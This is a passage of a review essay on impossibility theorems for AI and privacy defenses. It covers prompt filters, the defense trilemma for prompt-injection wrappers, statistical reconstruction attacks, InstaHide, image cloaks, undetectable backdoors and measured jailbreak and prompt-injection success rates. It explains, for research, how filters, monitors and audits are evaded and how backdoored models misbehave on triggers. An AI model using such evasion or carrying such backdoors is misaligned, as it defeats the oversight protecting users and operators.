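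In October 2025, three months after the theorem appeared, Fairoze and colleagues reported a similar gap in several deployed chatbots, whose models could understand requests that their protections failed to recognise. They credited the theorem as their inspiration. Yuan and colleagues had already published an attack on a similar weakness in 2024, so the theorem was not the first warning. It is also uncertain whether the theorem applies to these chatbots, because it is about external filters. Quanta Magazine describes the protections that way, but Ball and colleagues describe them as mechanisms inside the models.

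Ball and colleagues' own experiments fit the theorem only loosely. One of their two filters, Llama Guard 2, let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. But the theorem requires a filter much weaker than the model it guards, and Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, while one of the models it guarded has only 3 billion. The prompts were also ordinary ones with no puzzles in them. The result shows that this filter missed many jailbreak prompts, a flaw that better training might fix.

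Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that screen the model's answers applies even to filters that take longer to run than the model. However, the proof uses a model and a definition of harm chosen for the purpose. Under that definition, recognising a harmful answer takes far more computation than any practical filter can do. Real harms can also be hard to recognise, as when a business plan quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

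Ball and colleagues also connect filters with watermarks. A filter could try to destroy a hidden instruction by rewording the prompt, much as an attacker paraphrases a text to remove its watermark. They proved that if a watermark can survive a given class of edits, an instruction can be hidden so that it survives them too. Progress on robust watermarks therefore also helps attackers get past filters that work by rewording.

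### The defense trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma*, from April 2026, studies wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Its main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or other material that a user gives to the model. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to a prompt x departs from acceptable behaviour. The prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The theorem states that no wrapper D can meet all three of these conditions:

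- D is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewritten versions.
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- D turns every prompt into a safe one.

The proof is easiest to follow if every prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that number, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are safe. A continuous wrapper can't jump at 0.5, so it leaves 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper has failed to make it safe.

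The general proof works for any connected space, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces. If D is continuous, the prompts it leaves unchanged form a closed set, so the set contains every point its members approach. This set includes all the safe prompts. The safe region is open because f is continuous, so any prompt close enough to a safe one is also safe. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it isn't closed, and safe prompts approach some point z outside it. D leaves z unchanged, and the score of z is exactly τ.

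The prompt z may do no harm. In the example, a wrapper could replace every number above 0.5 with 0.5. This wrapper would be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and never allow a score above the threshold τ. It fails only because the theorem requires scores strictly below τ, and a designer could set τ slightly below the level at which real harm begins. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is "true but harmless" in such cases.

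A further theorem identifies prompts that stay clearly unsafe. It predicts that D will fail on any prompt x for which

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) × (distance from x to z)

Here K limits how much D can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that D moves a prompt. A wrapper that lowers scores efficiently has a large ℓ, and the formula may then predict no failures. The theorem is strongest against wrappers that move prompts in directions that do little to lower their scores.

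### What the computer verified

The whole theory is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It has about 360 theorems in 46 files, with no steps left unproved. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe real prompts and wrappers.

Real prompts are strings of tokens, with nothing between two neighbouring strings. The paper shows that the theorem fails in a space with gaps. For example, if there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, a wrapper that turns both into the safe one meets all three conditions.

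The paper answers that a continuous function can be drawn through any finite set of scores, and the theorem then applies to that function. But the troublesome point z may lie between the real prompts, so nobody could type it. Drawing a continuous function through the scores also doesn't make the wrapper continuous. The project page for *The Defense Trilemma* argues that wrappers based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, are effectively continuous. That may be true of some wrappers, but only experiments can establish it.

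A separate theorem, which does not assume continuity, shows that for a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly an obstacle, since a wrapper can deliberately replace every dangerous request with the same harmless sentence.

The paper is open about what it leaves out. Its exclusions include:

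- safety training and changes to the model's architecture
- blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defenses, and human review
- systems that adapt their threshold
- systems that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it

These cover most protections that companies use. The introduction nevertheless gives input classifiers and Llama Guard as examples of the structure that the theorem rules out, although both return verdicts on prompts.

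Even a defense that rewrites prompts may claim too little for the theorem to contradict. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a wrapper that transforms the text of each prompt by a fixed rule. The paper disclaims robustness against attackers who know the rule, and its experiments cover only attackers who don't know a defense is present. The trilemma shows that such a wrapper can't be perfect, but nobody had claimed that it was.

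### Predictions that could not fail

*The Defense Trilemma* pairs ten predictions with papers that had already been published, so these are postdictions. A second table compares nine predictions with maps of model behaviour that largely the same group had released two months earlier. According to the table, no experiment had directly tested one of the nine.

The paper also reports new experiments, which at least came after the theory. The largest used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and prompts sorted into a grid by two features of their wording. Another model scored the responses. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe.

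The main test of the formula used a wrapper that leaves every prompt unchanged. For this wrapper ℓ is 0, so the formula predicts a failure in every cell where f(x) is above τ. Because the prompts are unchanged, the observed failures occur in those same cells, so the match in all 66 cells was guaranteed.

Another test used a wrapper that changes every prompt, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that would lower the score fastest. The formula predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. This is a fairer test, though nobody would deploy a wrapper that does so little to make prompts safer. The table compares these results with those for wrappers that move unsafe prompts toward safe ones in discrete jumps.

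| Wrapper | Continuous | Cells predicted to stay unsafe | Cells that stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves prompts unchanged | yes | 66 | 66 |
| Moves prompts almost sideways | yes | 3 | 68 |
| Jumps up to 1 grid step | no | no prediction | 55 |
| Jumps up to 3 grid steps | no | no prediction | 29 |
| Jumps up to 5 grid steps | no | no prediction | 3 |
| Jumps up to 8 grid steps | no | no prediction | 0 |

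The best wrapper removed every unsafe cell by giving up continuity, as the theorem allows. It was given every cell's score in advance, whereas a real wrapper would have to estimate the scores. But the result suggests that designers can drop continuity with little loss, and that the practical difficulty is recognising unsafe prompts.

### Defenses that remain possible

Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give the usual objection to such a filter, which is that people could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that it would itself need to be made safe. However, a filter could spend as much computation on the narrow task of judging prompts as the model spends on answering them, and still be unable to replace the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald also mention a stronger reservation, that attackers could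 design prompts to fool the filter itself, so a filter with equal power could still fail even though the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

Another option is to monitor the model's internal states. In Ball and colleagues' proof, M′ recovers the forbidden request in plain form before answering it. A monitor that could read the internal states at that moment might catch the request without solving the puzzle. A malicious developer could try to disguise those states too, and no theorem guarantees that the monitor would succeed. MIT CSAIL's *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, a seminar abstract, makes the more modest point that auditors need access to a model's weights.

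Some protections work well because their task is narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secret values. A simple program that checked each answer for those values prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually broke. The program only had to look for a short list of strings, and no such list exists for dangerous advice in general. The paper says input filters fail because a request can be worded in endless ways. This explanation does not depend on cryptography or topology.

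Imperfect protection can also be worth having, as NIST emphasised when it announced the publication of Vassilev's proof about guardrails. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* likewise rules out only perfect prevention. It advises companies to assume that some injected instructions will get through and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

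## Did privacy theory and cryptography give earlier warnings?

Users were sharing jailbreaks before anyone had proved a theorem about them, but in privacy research one theorem came long before the attack it predicted. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that accurate statistics can reveal the records behind them, and more than 14 years passed before researchers used this result to break a commercial product. Newer arguments about encoded training images, cloaked photographs and hidden backdoors gave much less warning, and the one about backdoors is hard to test.

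### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

Government agencies often publish totals for groups so that no figure describes a single person or business. This can fail when the groups overlap, as in an example adapted from Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. An agency publishes these numbers of employees:

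- both North Bend businesses: 14
- both South Bend businesses: 12
- both breweries: 17
- both publicly owned businesses: 15

The last two figures add up to 32, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 12 employees leaves 20, so the North Bend brewery has 10. The other three numbers follow by subtraction.

An agency can prevent such exact subtraction by adding a small error to each figure. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that small errors don't stop an attacker who gets enough answers. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and will say how many patients in any group have a certain disease, with an error of at most 5. The attacker knows who the patients are, asks about every possible group, and looks for any list of diagnoses that fits all the answers to within 5.

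Such a list can't be far wrong. If it marked 11 ill patients as healthy, one of the attacker's questions was about exactly those 11. The true answer was 11, so the hospital said at least 6. The list implies 0, so the attacker would have rejected it. The list can therefore miss at most 10 ill patients and, by the same reasoning, mark at most 10 healthy ones as ill, which leaves at least 80 correct diagnoses.

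This attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, far too many to ask. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs a number of questions proportional to n, the number of patients. The attacker asks about random groups of patients and lets each diagnosis be any number between 0 and 1. This makes it easy to find a list that fits the answers using linear programming, a standard method. The attacker then rounds each number to 0 or 1 to get the diagnoses. This works if the errors in the answers are well below √n, which is 10 for a hundred patients and 1,000 for a million.

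*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why larger errors can stop this attack without giving real privacy. For example, the hospital could base all its answers on a random half of its patients and double the counts. The errors would be around √n, and nobody could learn the diagnoses of the patients left out. But the answers could still reveal everything about the patients in the sample.

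### A defense built around the limit

The theorem led to differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result:

Pr[result with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it]

The same must hold when the two sides are swapped. Here ε measures privacy loss, not changes to images. If ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5%.

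One person changes a count by at most 1, so a single count needs random noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4/ε. Each further answer uses up some of the allowed privacy loss, ε. To publish 100 counts with a total ε of 1, the simplest method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each. More careful methods need noise that grows only roughly with the square root of the number of answers. For n questions about n people, the noise is about √n, the level at which Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack stops working. Some sets of statistics need much less noise, such as a table of people by age group, because each person affects only one entry.

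The theorem thus lets designers choose between answering a few questions accurately and answering many roughly. The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker already knows.

### Diffix

Aircloak sold a system called Diffix that promised more than this budget allows. Analysts could ask unlimited questions about a private database and get answers with little noise. Aircloak advertised Diffix as meeting European standards for anonymous data, and from December 2017 to May 2018 it offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

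Diffix partly protected against Dinur and Nissim's method by adding a layer of noise for every condition in a question. An analyst who picked out a random group by listing its members would therefore get a very noisy answer. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, found a way to pick out such groups with a single condition. They multiplied each client's number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and selected the clients for whom a certain digit of the result was below 5. This selected about half the clients, almost at random.

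They tested the attack on real loans from a Czech bank, trying to identify which ones had a particular status. For a group of 73 clients, they asked 3,500 questions and got answers with noise of standard deviation 4, below √n, which was about 8.5. A few errors were larger, so they used a 2007 version of the attack that tolerates occasional bad answers. It correctly recovered the status of every loan in this group and three others.

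Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) describes how Dick, Joseph and Schutzman got around the ban that year. In a database of taxi rides, they took their random digits from each ride's starting latitude, a column Diffix didn't treat as identifying. They recovered passengers' payment methods with over 95% accuracy. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. A later redesign, *Diffix Elm* (2022), no longer lets analysts specify which people an answer covers, but its documentation describes a version of the attack that still works on columns of random text.

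Few forecasts in this field were as specific as the theorem, which identified the kind of system at risk, how much noise would be too little, and the method of attack. It didn't show how to phrase the questions, and Cohen and Nissim had to experiment to work that out. They also give a reason the published proof had so little effect on such products. European law considers the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, so a vendor can dismiss an attack as purely theoretical until somebody carries it out.

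### The US census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people counted in the 2010 US census, or almost 500 per person. To protect privacy, it swapped some households between areas before publication and otherwise relied on publishing only totals. In 2018 its researchers tried to rebuild the individual records from those statistics. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, call the work the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that the reconstruction Dinur and Nissim had predicted is feasible at scale.

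Census tables aren't answers to random questions, so they match the theorem less closely than Diffix does, but the principle is the same. The researchers searched for lists of people that fit all the tables they used. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published data alone that every reconstructed record was right, with ages in 38 groups. These were the records after swapping, but an attacker could still infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people in these blocks who weren't in their block's most common group.

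Critics dispute how much the attack reveals. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputed an earlier claim that the attack could identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would link the records to different identities. This objection is serious where several reconstructions fit, but it matters little for the 97 million people whose records an attacker can confirm. Others have said that the attack does no better than guessing. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* reports attacks that clearly outperform guesses based on the general population and can rank the reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real.

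The Bureau's own attack led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) reversed that decision and banned random noise from all new census statistics. Under the order, coarsening (rounding figures or merging groups) is the preferred method, and the Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort. A spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

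Dinur and Nissim's proof depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they are random. If the hospital in the example rounded every count to the nearest ten, its errors would be at most 5 and the attacker would still recover at least 80 diagnoses. Coarsening can protect people if the Census Bureau also publishes far fewer figures. Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, expects this to make the data for drawing voting districts unusable for most mapmakers. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau promises a sample of the new kind of data in mid-2027, which researchers could test for resistance to reconstruction.

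### InstaHide

Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to share their scans. *InstaHide* (2020) proposed that they share scrambled versions instead and train on those. To encode a private image, InstaHide takes a randomly weighted average of that image, another private image and two or more public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random.

Carlini and colleagues broke the scheme within months, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). The random flips hide only whether each value was positive or negative, so the attackers took absolute values. Every private image went into many encodings, so the attackers trained a neural network to recognise which encodings shared a source. They then solved for the image that best explained each group. The computing cost under $20, according to *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize,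 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020).

The same paper has a theorem that no scheme of this type can make pictures indistinguishable if its encodings are useful for many tasks. Suppose people can use one set of encoded photographs to train separate classifiers for glasses, smiles, beards and many other features, and each classifier works on encoded photographs. Anyone can then run all the classifiers on a single encoding and learn many facts about the hidden picture. Those facts are usually enough to tell which of two candidate pictures the encoding came from.

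The theorem didn't predict the break of InstaHide, because it appeared together with the attack in November 2020, after InstaHide was introduced. It also concerns a different failure, which is that an attacker can tell two candidate pictures apart. That is much easier than recovering an unknown picture, as the attack on InstaHide did. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't rule out schemes that protect against recovery.

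Cryptographers did have an older result that bears on such schemes. No protocol in which each party sends only one message can meet their usual standard for joint computation on private data, because whoever receives a message from one party, such as a hospital, can combine it with invented data and train as many models as they like. But InstaHide's designers had not claimed to meet that standard. Carlini's main complaint is that they never defined privacy, so there was no claim that a theorem or experiment could refute until they released a set of encoded images as a challenge. His team solved the challenge within a week. The designers replied that they had never meant InstaHide to be as secure as the encryption used for critical systems.

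They could also point to changes that stopped the attack. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that randomly altering the images before encoding them defeats Carlini and colleagues' method, and then broke the improved scheme with their own attack.

### Cloaked photographs

Fawkes and LowKey are programs that slightly alter a person's photographs before they go online. If a company trains a facial recognition system on the altered photographs, the system should later fail to recognise that person in an ordinary one. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times when *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that this kind of protection can't last.

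A company that runs a spam filter can update it after each new trick, but someone who has posted a cloaked photograph can't change the copies that others have already saved. The cloak has to fool every model that anyone ever trains on those copies, so a company trying to defeat it needs only one model that works. Because the cloaking programs are public, the company can use them to make cloaked pictures and train a model on those. It can also wait for better models, which may be unaffected by the cloak even if nobody designed them to be.

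This argument about the order of moves is supported by experiments, but it isn't an impossibility theorem, and nobody has proved that a cloak can't fool all future models. However, friends can still recognise the person in a cloaked photograph, so it must contain the information a better model would need. The argument is weaker for people who need protection only briefly, or who would settle for making recognition more expensive.

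The warning about Fawkes and LowKey came with no lead time, because the same paper that gave it also demonstrated the failure. Tools for artists are a better test. Glaze, released in 2023, alters digital paintings so that image generators trained on them won't learn to copy the artist's style. Artists who use it also publish first and can't recall their pictures. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that imitators could get past Glaze and two similar tools with simple methods, such as enlarging the pictures with ordinary upscaling software. A related tool, Nightshade, alters pictures to corrupt the models trained on them. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detects and removes Nightshade's alterations.

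These results agree with the forecast, but they don't test its most distinctive claim, that attackers can wait for future models. Imitators didn't need to wait because existing software was enough. A cloak that withstood every attack available when it was released, then failed years later, would be stronger evidence for that claim.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A bank that hires another company to train a model may want to check it for backdoors. A backdoor is a secret way to alter an input slightly so that the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such checks in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

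The first method applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The dishonest company adds a hidden step that checks the fine details of each input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Only the company has the key needed to make one. An auditor who can submit inputs but can't see inside the model has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so the model appears to behave exactly like a model without the hidden step. An auditor who can read the program might notice the extra step.

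The second result covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to training methods that compute random features of each input and then fit a simple classifier to them. A dishonest company can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draw the random numbers that define the features from a distribution with a hidden pattern, which acts as the backdoor. If certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones.

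The paper concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is too broad if read as covering every backdoor. Like the theorem about prompt filters, the proofs show that some models exist whose backdoors an auditor can't detect. They don't show that anyone has built such a model outside a research paper. The result for auditors with full access also doesn't cover large neural networks trained in the ordinary way.

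Detectors do catch other backdoors. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations predicted, almost without error, when the models would misbehave. The researchers had planted these backdoors by ordinary training, without using cryptography to hide them, so the detectors' success doesn't contradict the theorems.

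Failures to find a backdoor are even less informative, because a model without a backdoor and a model with a perfectly hidden one would both pass every audit. Evidence could come if a company confessed or someone saw an attacker use the key. Someone could also refute the forecast for a particular construction by detecting its backdoor efficiently, but that would mean breaking the underlying cryptographic assumption, which specialists have tried to do for years.

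The theorems also don't rule out defenses that work without detection. In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that, for some simple tasks, a defender can provably remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear rule, the defender can query the model at random points, which the attacker can't control, and use the results to work out the correct answer for a suspicious input.

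### Where theory came early

The table gives the lead time for each argument and the main defenses it concerns.

| Argument | Date | Defense | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinur and Nissim | June 2003 | Diffix | Broken in 2017–18 and again in 2020 | over 14 years |
| Dinur and Nissim | June 2003 | 2010 census tables | Census Bureau rebuilt records in 2018 | about 15 years |
| Carlini and colleagues | November 2020 | InstaHide | Broken in the same paper | none |
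| Radiya-Dixit and colleagues | June 2021 | Fawkes and LowKey | Broken in the same paper | none |
| Radiya-Dixit and colleagues | June 2021 | Glaze and similar tools | Broken in 2024 | about 3 years |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | April 2022 | Audits for backdoors | Hard to observe | unknown |

The arguments with long lead times are about information that the defender has to release and can't take back. A statistical agency can't withdraw a table, or an artist a picture, once people have downloaded copies. An attacker can study the material for years and use methods that didn't exist when the defender released it.

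Anyone could also check the main condition of these arguments without attacking the defense. Aircloak advertised unlimited questions and small errors, and users of Glaze publish their work before imitators respond. The theorem about watermarks depends on how quickly a random walk mixes, and the geometric theorems depend on how photographs are distributed. Researchers could learn both only from experiments.

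Aircloak and the makers of cloaking tools also couldn't avoid the problem without giving up what made their products attractive. More noise would have made Diffix's answers less useful, and stronger cloaks would have made the pictures look worse.

Lead times were long partly because suitable targets appeared late. Diffix didn't exist in 2003, and the 2010 census tables had been public for only about seven years when the Bureau's researchers rebuilt the records.

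## How much did the theorems add to what was already expected?

If everyone already expected nearly every defense to fail, a theorem published years before a break could still add nothing. How much the theorems added therefore depends on how often defenses fail in general.

### How often defenses fail

Most of the evidence comes from papers in which one team attacks several published defenses. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers from the previous year. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector did no better than random guessing.

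*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines all nine defenses at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, but not proven, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. Its attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied. They chose the defenses from papers at three leading conferences, took only one per idea, and reported on every one they had initially selected. By then nearly all designers were testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017, but their tests were still too weak.

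*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied nine defenses that adjust themselves to each input and found that the original papers had overstated the robustness of all nine. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language model defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, including Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training from 2024. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar test by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed each of the eight defenses they tried more than half of the time.

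The first five studies cover 53 defenses, and the attackers refuted the claims made for 51 of them (96%). This share depends on what counts as a break. Only four of the nine defenses from 2022 lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Five of the nine were additions to a model that was already robust. One of these had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, but Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, the same as the model achieved without the addition. All nine lost more than half of the protection they were reported to add.

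A broader sample gives a much lower figure. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran one automatic set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Nearly all had lower accuracy under attack than their designers had reported, but only 13, about a quarter, fell short by more than ten percentage points. Because these attacks don't adapt to each defense, the true number of breaks may be higher.

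Evaluators also have reason to choose defenses they expect to break. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers seldom regard a single break as a contribution, so attack papers tend to present weaknesses that defeat many defenses at once. An attacker who fails has even less to publish. The paper counts over thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, but its search found 1,652 papers that might propose such defenses, most of which have probably never faced an independent attack. Testing them all would be difficult, because the team could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 varied papers with public code.

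AI agents may eventually make the sample less selective. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent broke 21% of real-world defenses. In the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a combination of agents broke 37%. If agents could attack every defense that has working code, the failure rate would no longer depend on which defenses people chose to attack.

### Why predicting failure earns little credit

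The Brier score is a common measure of how good a set of probability forecasts is. For each defense, take the difference between the forecast probability of a break and the outcome, which is 1 for a break and 0 for survival. Square the difference and average the squares over all defenses. Lower scores are better. If 95% of defenses fall, someone who always forecasts a 95% chance of a break scores

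0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

Someone who always says 99% scores 0.0491, which is slightly worse.

If a theorem correctly rules out 40 of 100 defenses, a reader can forecast a 100% chance of a break for those 40 and about 92% for the other 60, of which 55 break. The score improves only to 0.0458. Narrowing down the survivors would help much more. A test that placed all five survivors in a group of ten would let the reader forecast 100% for the other 90 defenses and 50% for the ten, for a score of 0.025. Impossibility results seldom help in this way, because a defense that a theorem doesn't cover may still fail for another reason.

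The same theorem would be worth more in a field where defenses often survive. If only 25 of 100 defenses are broken, forecasting a 25% chance of a break for each one gives a score of 0.1875. A theorem that correctly ruled out ten of the 25 would reduce the score to 0.125.

A theorem can also add to what was expected by showing when an attack works, how to carry it out or how much effort it takes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others. A company deciding what to let such a model do would learn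 more from a theorem that predicted these rates than from a proof that some successful prompt exists.

### Scoring the cases

The table gives a verdict on each main result. A forecast correctly described a break before it happened. An explanation gives a possible reason for breaks that were already known or that appeared in the same paper. The "later defense" is one released or tested after the result appeared. Two entries are informal arguments, not theorems.

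| Result and date | First known break of that class | Later defense | Outcome | Did the assumptions hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from accurate statistics, 2003 | 2017–18 | Diffix | Two teams broke it | Yes | Forecast |
| Concentration of measure, 2018 | By 2017 | Newer adversarial training | Survives, with moderate robustness | No, not for photographs | False alarm |
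| Grey-square bound, 2019 | 2020 | Sabre (2024) | Accuracy fell to 0% | Yes, by arithmetic | Forecast |
| Limits of encoded images, 2020 | Same paper | InstaHide with altered images (2022) | A different attack broke it | Unclear; it concerns a different failure | Explanation |
| Detection nearly as hard as classification, 2021 | 2017 | Stratified rejection (2023) | Claim fits the theorem | Only indirect evidence | Explanation |
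| Cloaks can't be updated (informal), 2021 | Same paper | Glaze (2023) | Imitators got past it in 2024 | Partly tested | Forecast |
| Undetectable backdoors, 2022 | Unknown | Activation monitors (2024) | Caught backdoors hidden without cryptography | Audits can't tell | Open |
| AI-text detection bound, March 2023 | Same paper | Pangram (2026 version) | Catches ordinary AI text, misses much disguised text | No, not for ordinary text | False alarm |
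| Long prompts defeat alignment, April 2023 | Before the theorem | Circuit Breakers (2024) | Attackers defeated it in 2025 | Tested only with a stand-in | Explanation |
| Watermark removal, November 2023 | March 2023 | Adaptive (2024) | The proof's attack seldom worked | No, with the tools of early 2025 | False alarm so far |
| Unlearned knowledge returns in prompts (informal), July 2024 | 2025 | Filtered training data (2025) | Models used the supplied text | Yes, in an easy test | Forecast |
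| Limits of prompt filters, July 2025 | 2024 | Protections in deployed chatbots | Attackers got past several | Unclear for real systems | Explanation |
| Defense trilemma, April 2026 | Before the theorem | None that it clearly covers | No test yet | Tested only on purpose-built wrappers | Postdiction |
| Hidden knowledge after unlearning, 2026 | Early 2024 | None yet | No test yet | Partly tested | Explanation |

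Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, the watermark theorem counts as a false alarm only if we treat it as a forecast that the attack in its proof would work. We could instead class it as an explanation of why paraphrasing removes watermarks.

The reconstruction theorem added the most to what pessimists already expected, because it specified how much noise would be too little and how to carry out the attack.

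The grey-square bound also improves on a general forecast of failure, because it helps identify particular papers. One of the thirteen defenses from 2020, a set of models based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, far above chance. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 5% at a budget of only 0.031. But the bound doesn't help with a defense whose designers don't publish a figure for a budget as large as 0.5.

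The two informal arguments made correct forecasts but added less to what was already expected. Anyone who had followed the record of image defenses would have expected imitators to defeat Glaze. The unlearning forecast was more specific, but the model was given the answer when the forecast was tested.

### Would theory have ruled out the survivors?

Adversarial training is the best-known defense to have withstood attack. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* did not refute what Madry and colleagues had claimed for their version. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, and the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255. On ordinary images, the robust models score on average 12 percentage points below the best undefended model and about 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or a similar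 design.

A pessimist who relied on the failure rate would have wrongly expected adversarial training to fail, and so would anyone who applied the concentration theorems to photographs. The grey-square bound and Tramèr's reduction are both compatible with the success of adversarial training.

In 2018, the quality of the designers' own tests was a better clue to which defenses would survive than any theorem. Madry and colleagues had run all the checks for misleading gradients that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists. One check is whether an attacker with an unlimited budget always succeeds, which is the idea behind the grey-square bound. But a defense can pass such checks and still be broken. Croce and Hein found that even designers who tried to follow published guidelines sometimes evaluated their defenses badly.

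A certified defense has a proven guarantee, which holds unless the proof or the code contains a mistake. Evaluators often leave these defenses out, which makes defenses as a whole look weaker. The 2018 study excluded two papers with provable claims, and counting both as unbroken would lower its failure rate from seven of nine to seven of eleven.

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, so a few certificates can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual error rate below 0.1% and adds that certifying one image can take tens of thousands of runs of the network. The theorem about smoothing doesn't imply that valid certificates will fail.

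For language models, the most promising defenses restrict what a model can do after it has read a malicious instruction. CaMeL, for example, uses a separate program to check where data may go before the model's plan takes effect. *CapLite* (2026) reports 20 successful attacks on it in 13,935 trials across 15 small models, 17 of them on a single model. But the protection also often stopped useful work. On eight of the models, more than 15% of the trials ended with a plan that couldn't run.

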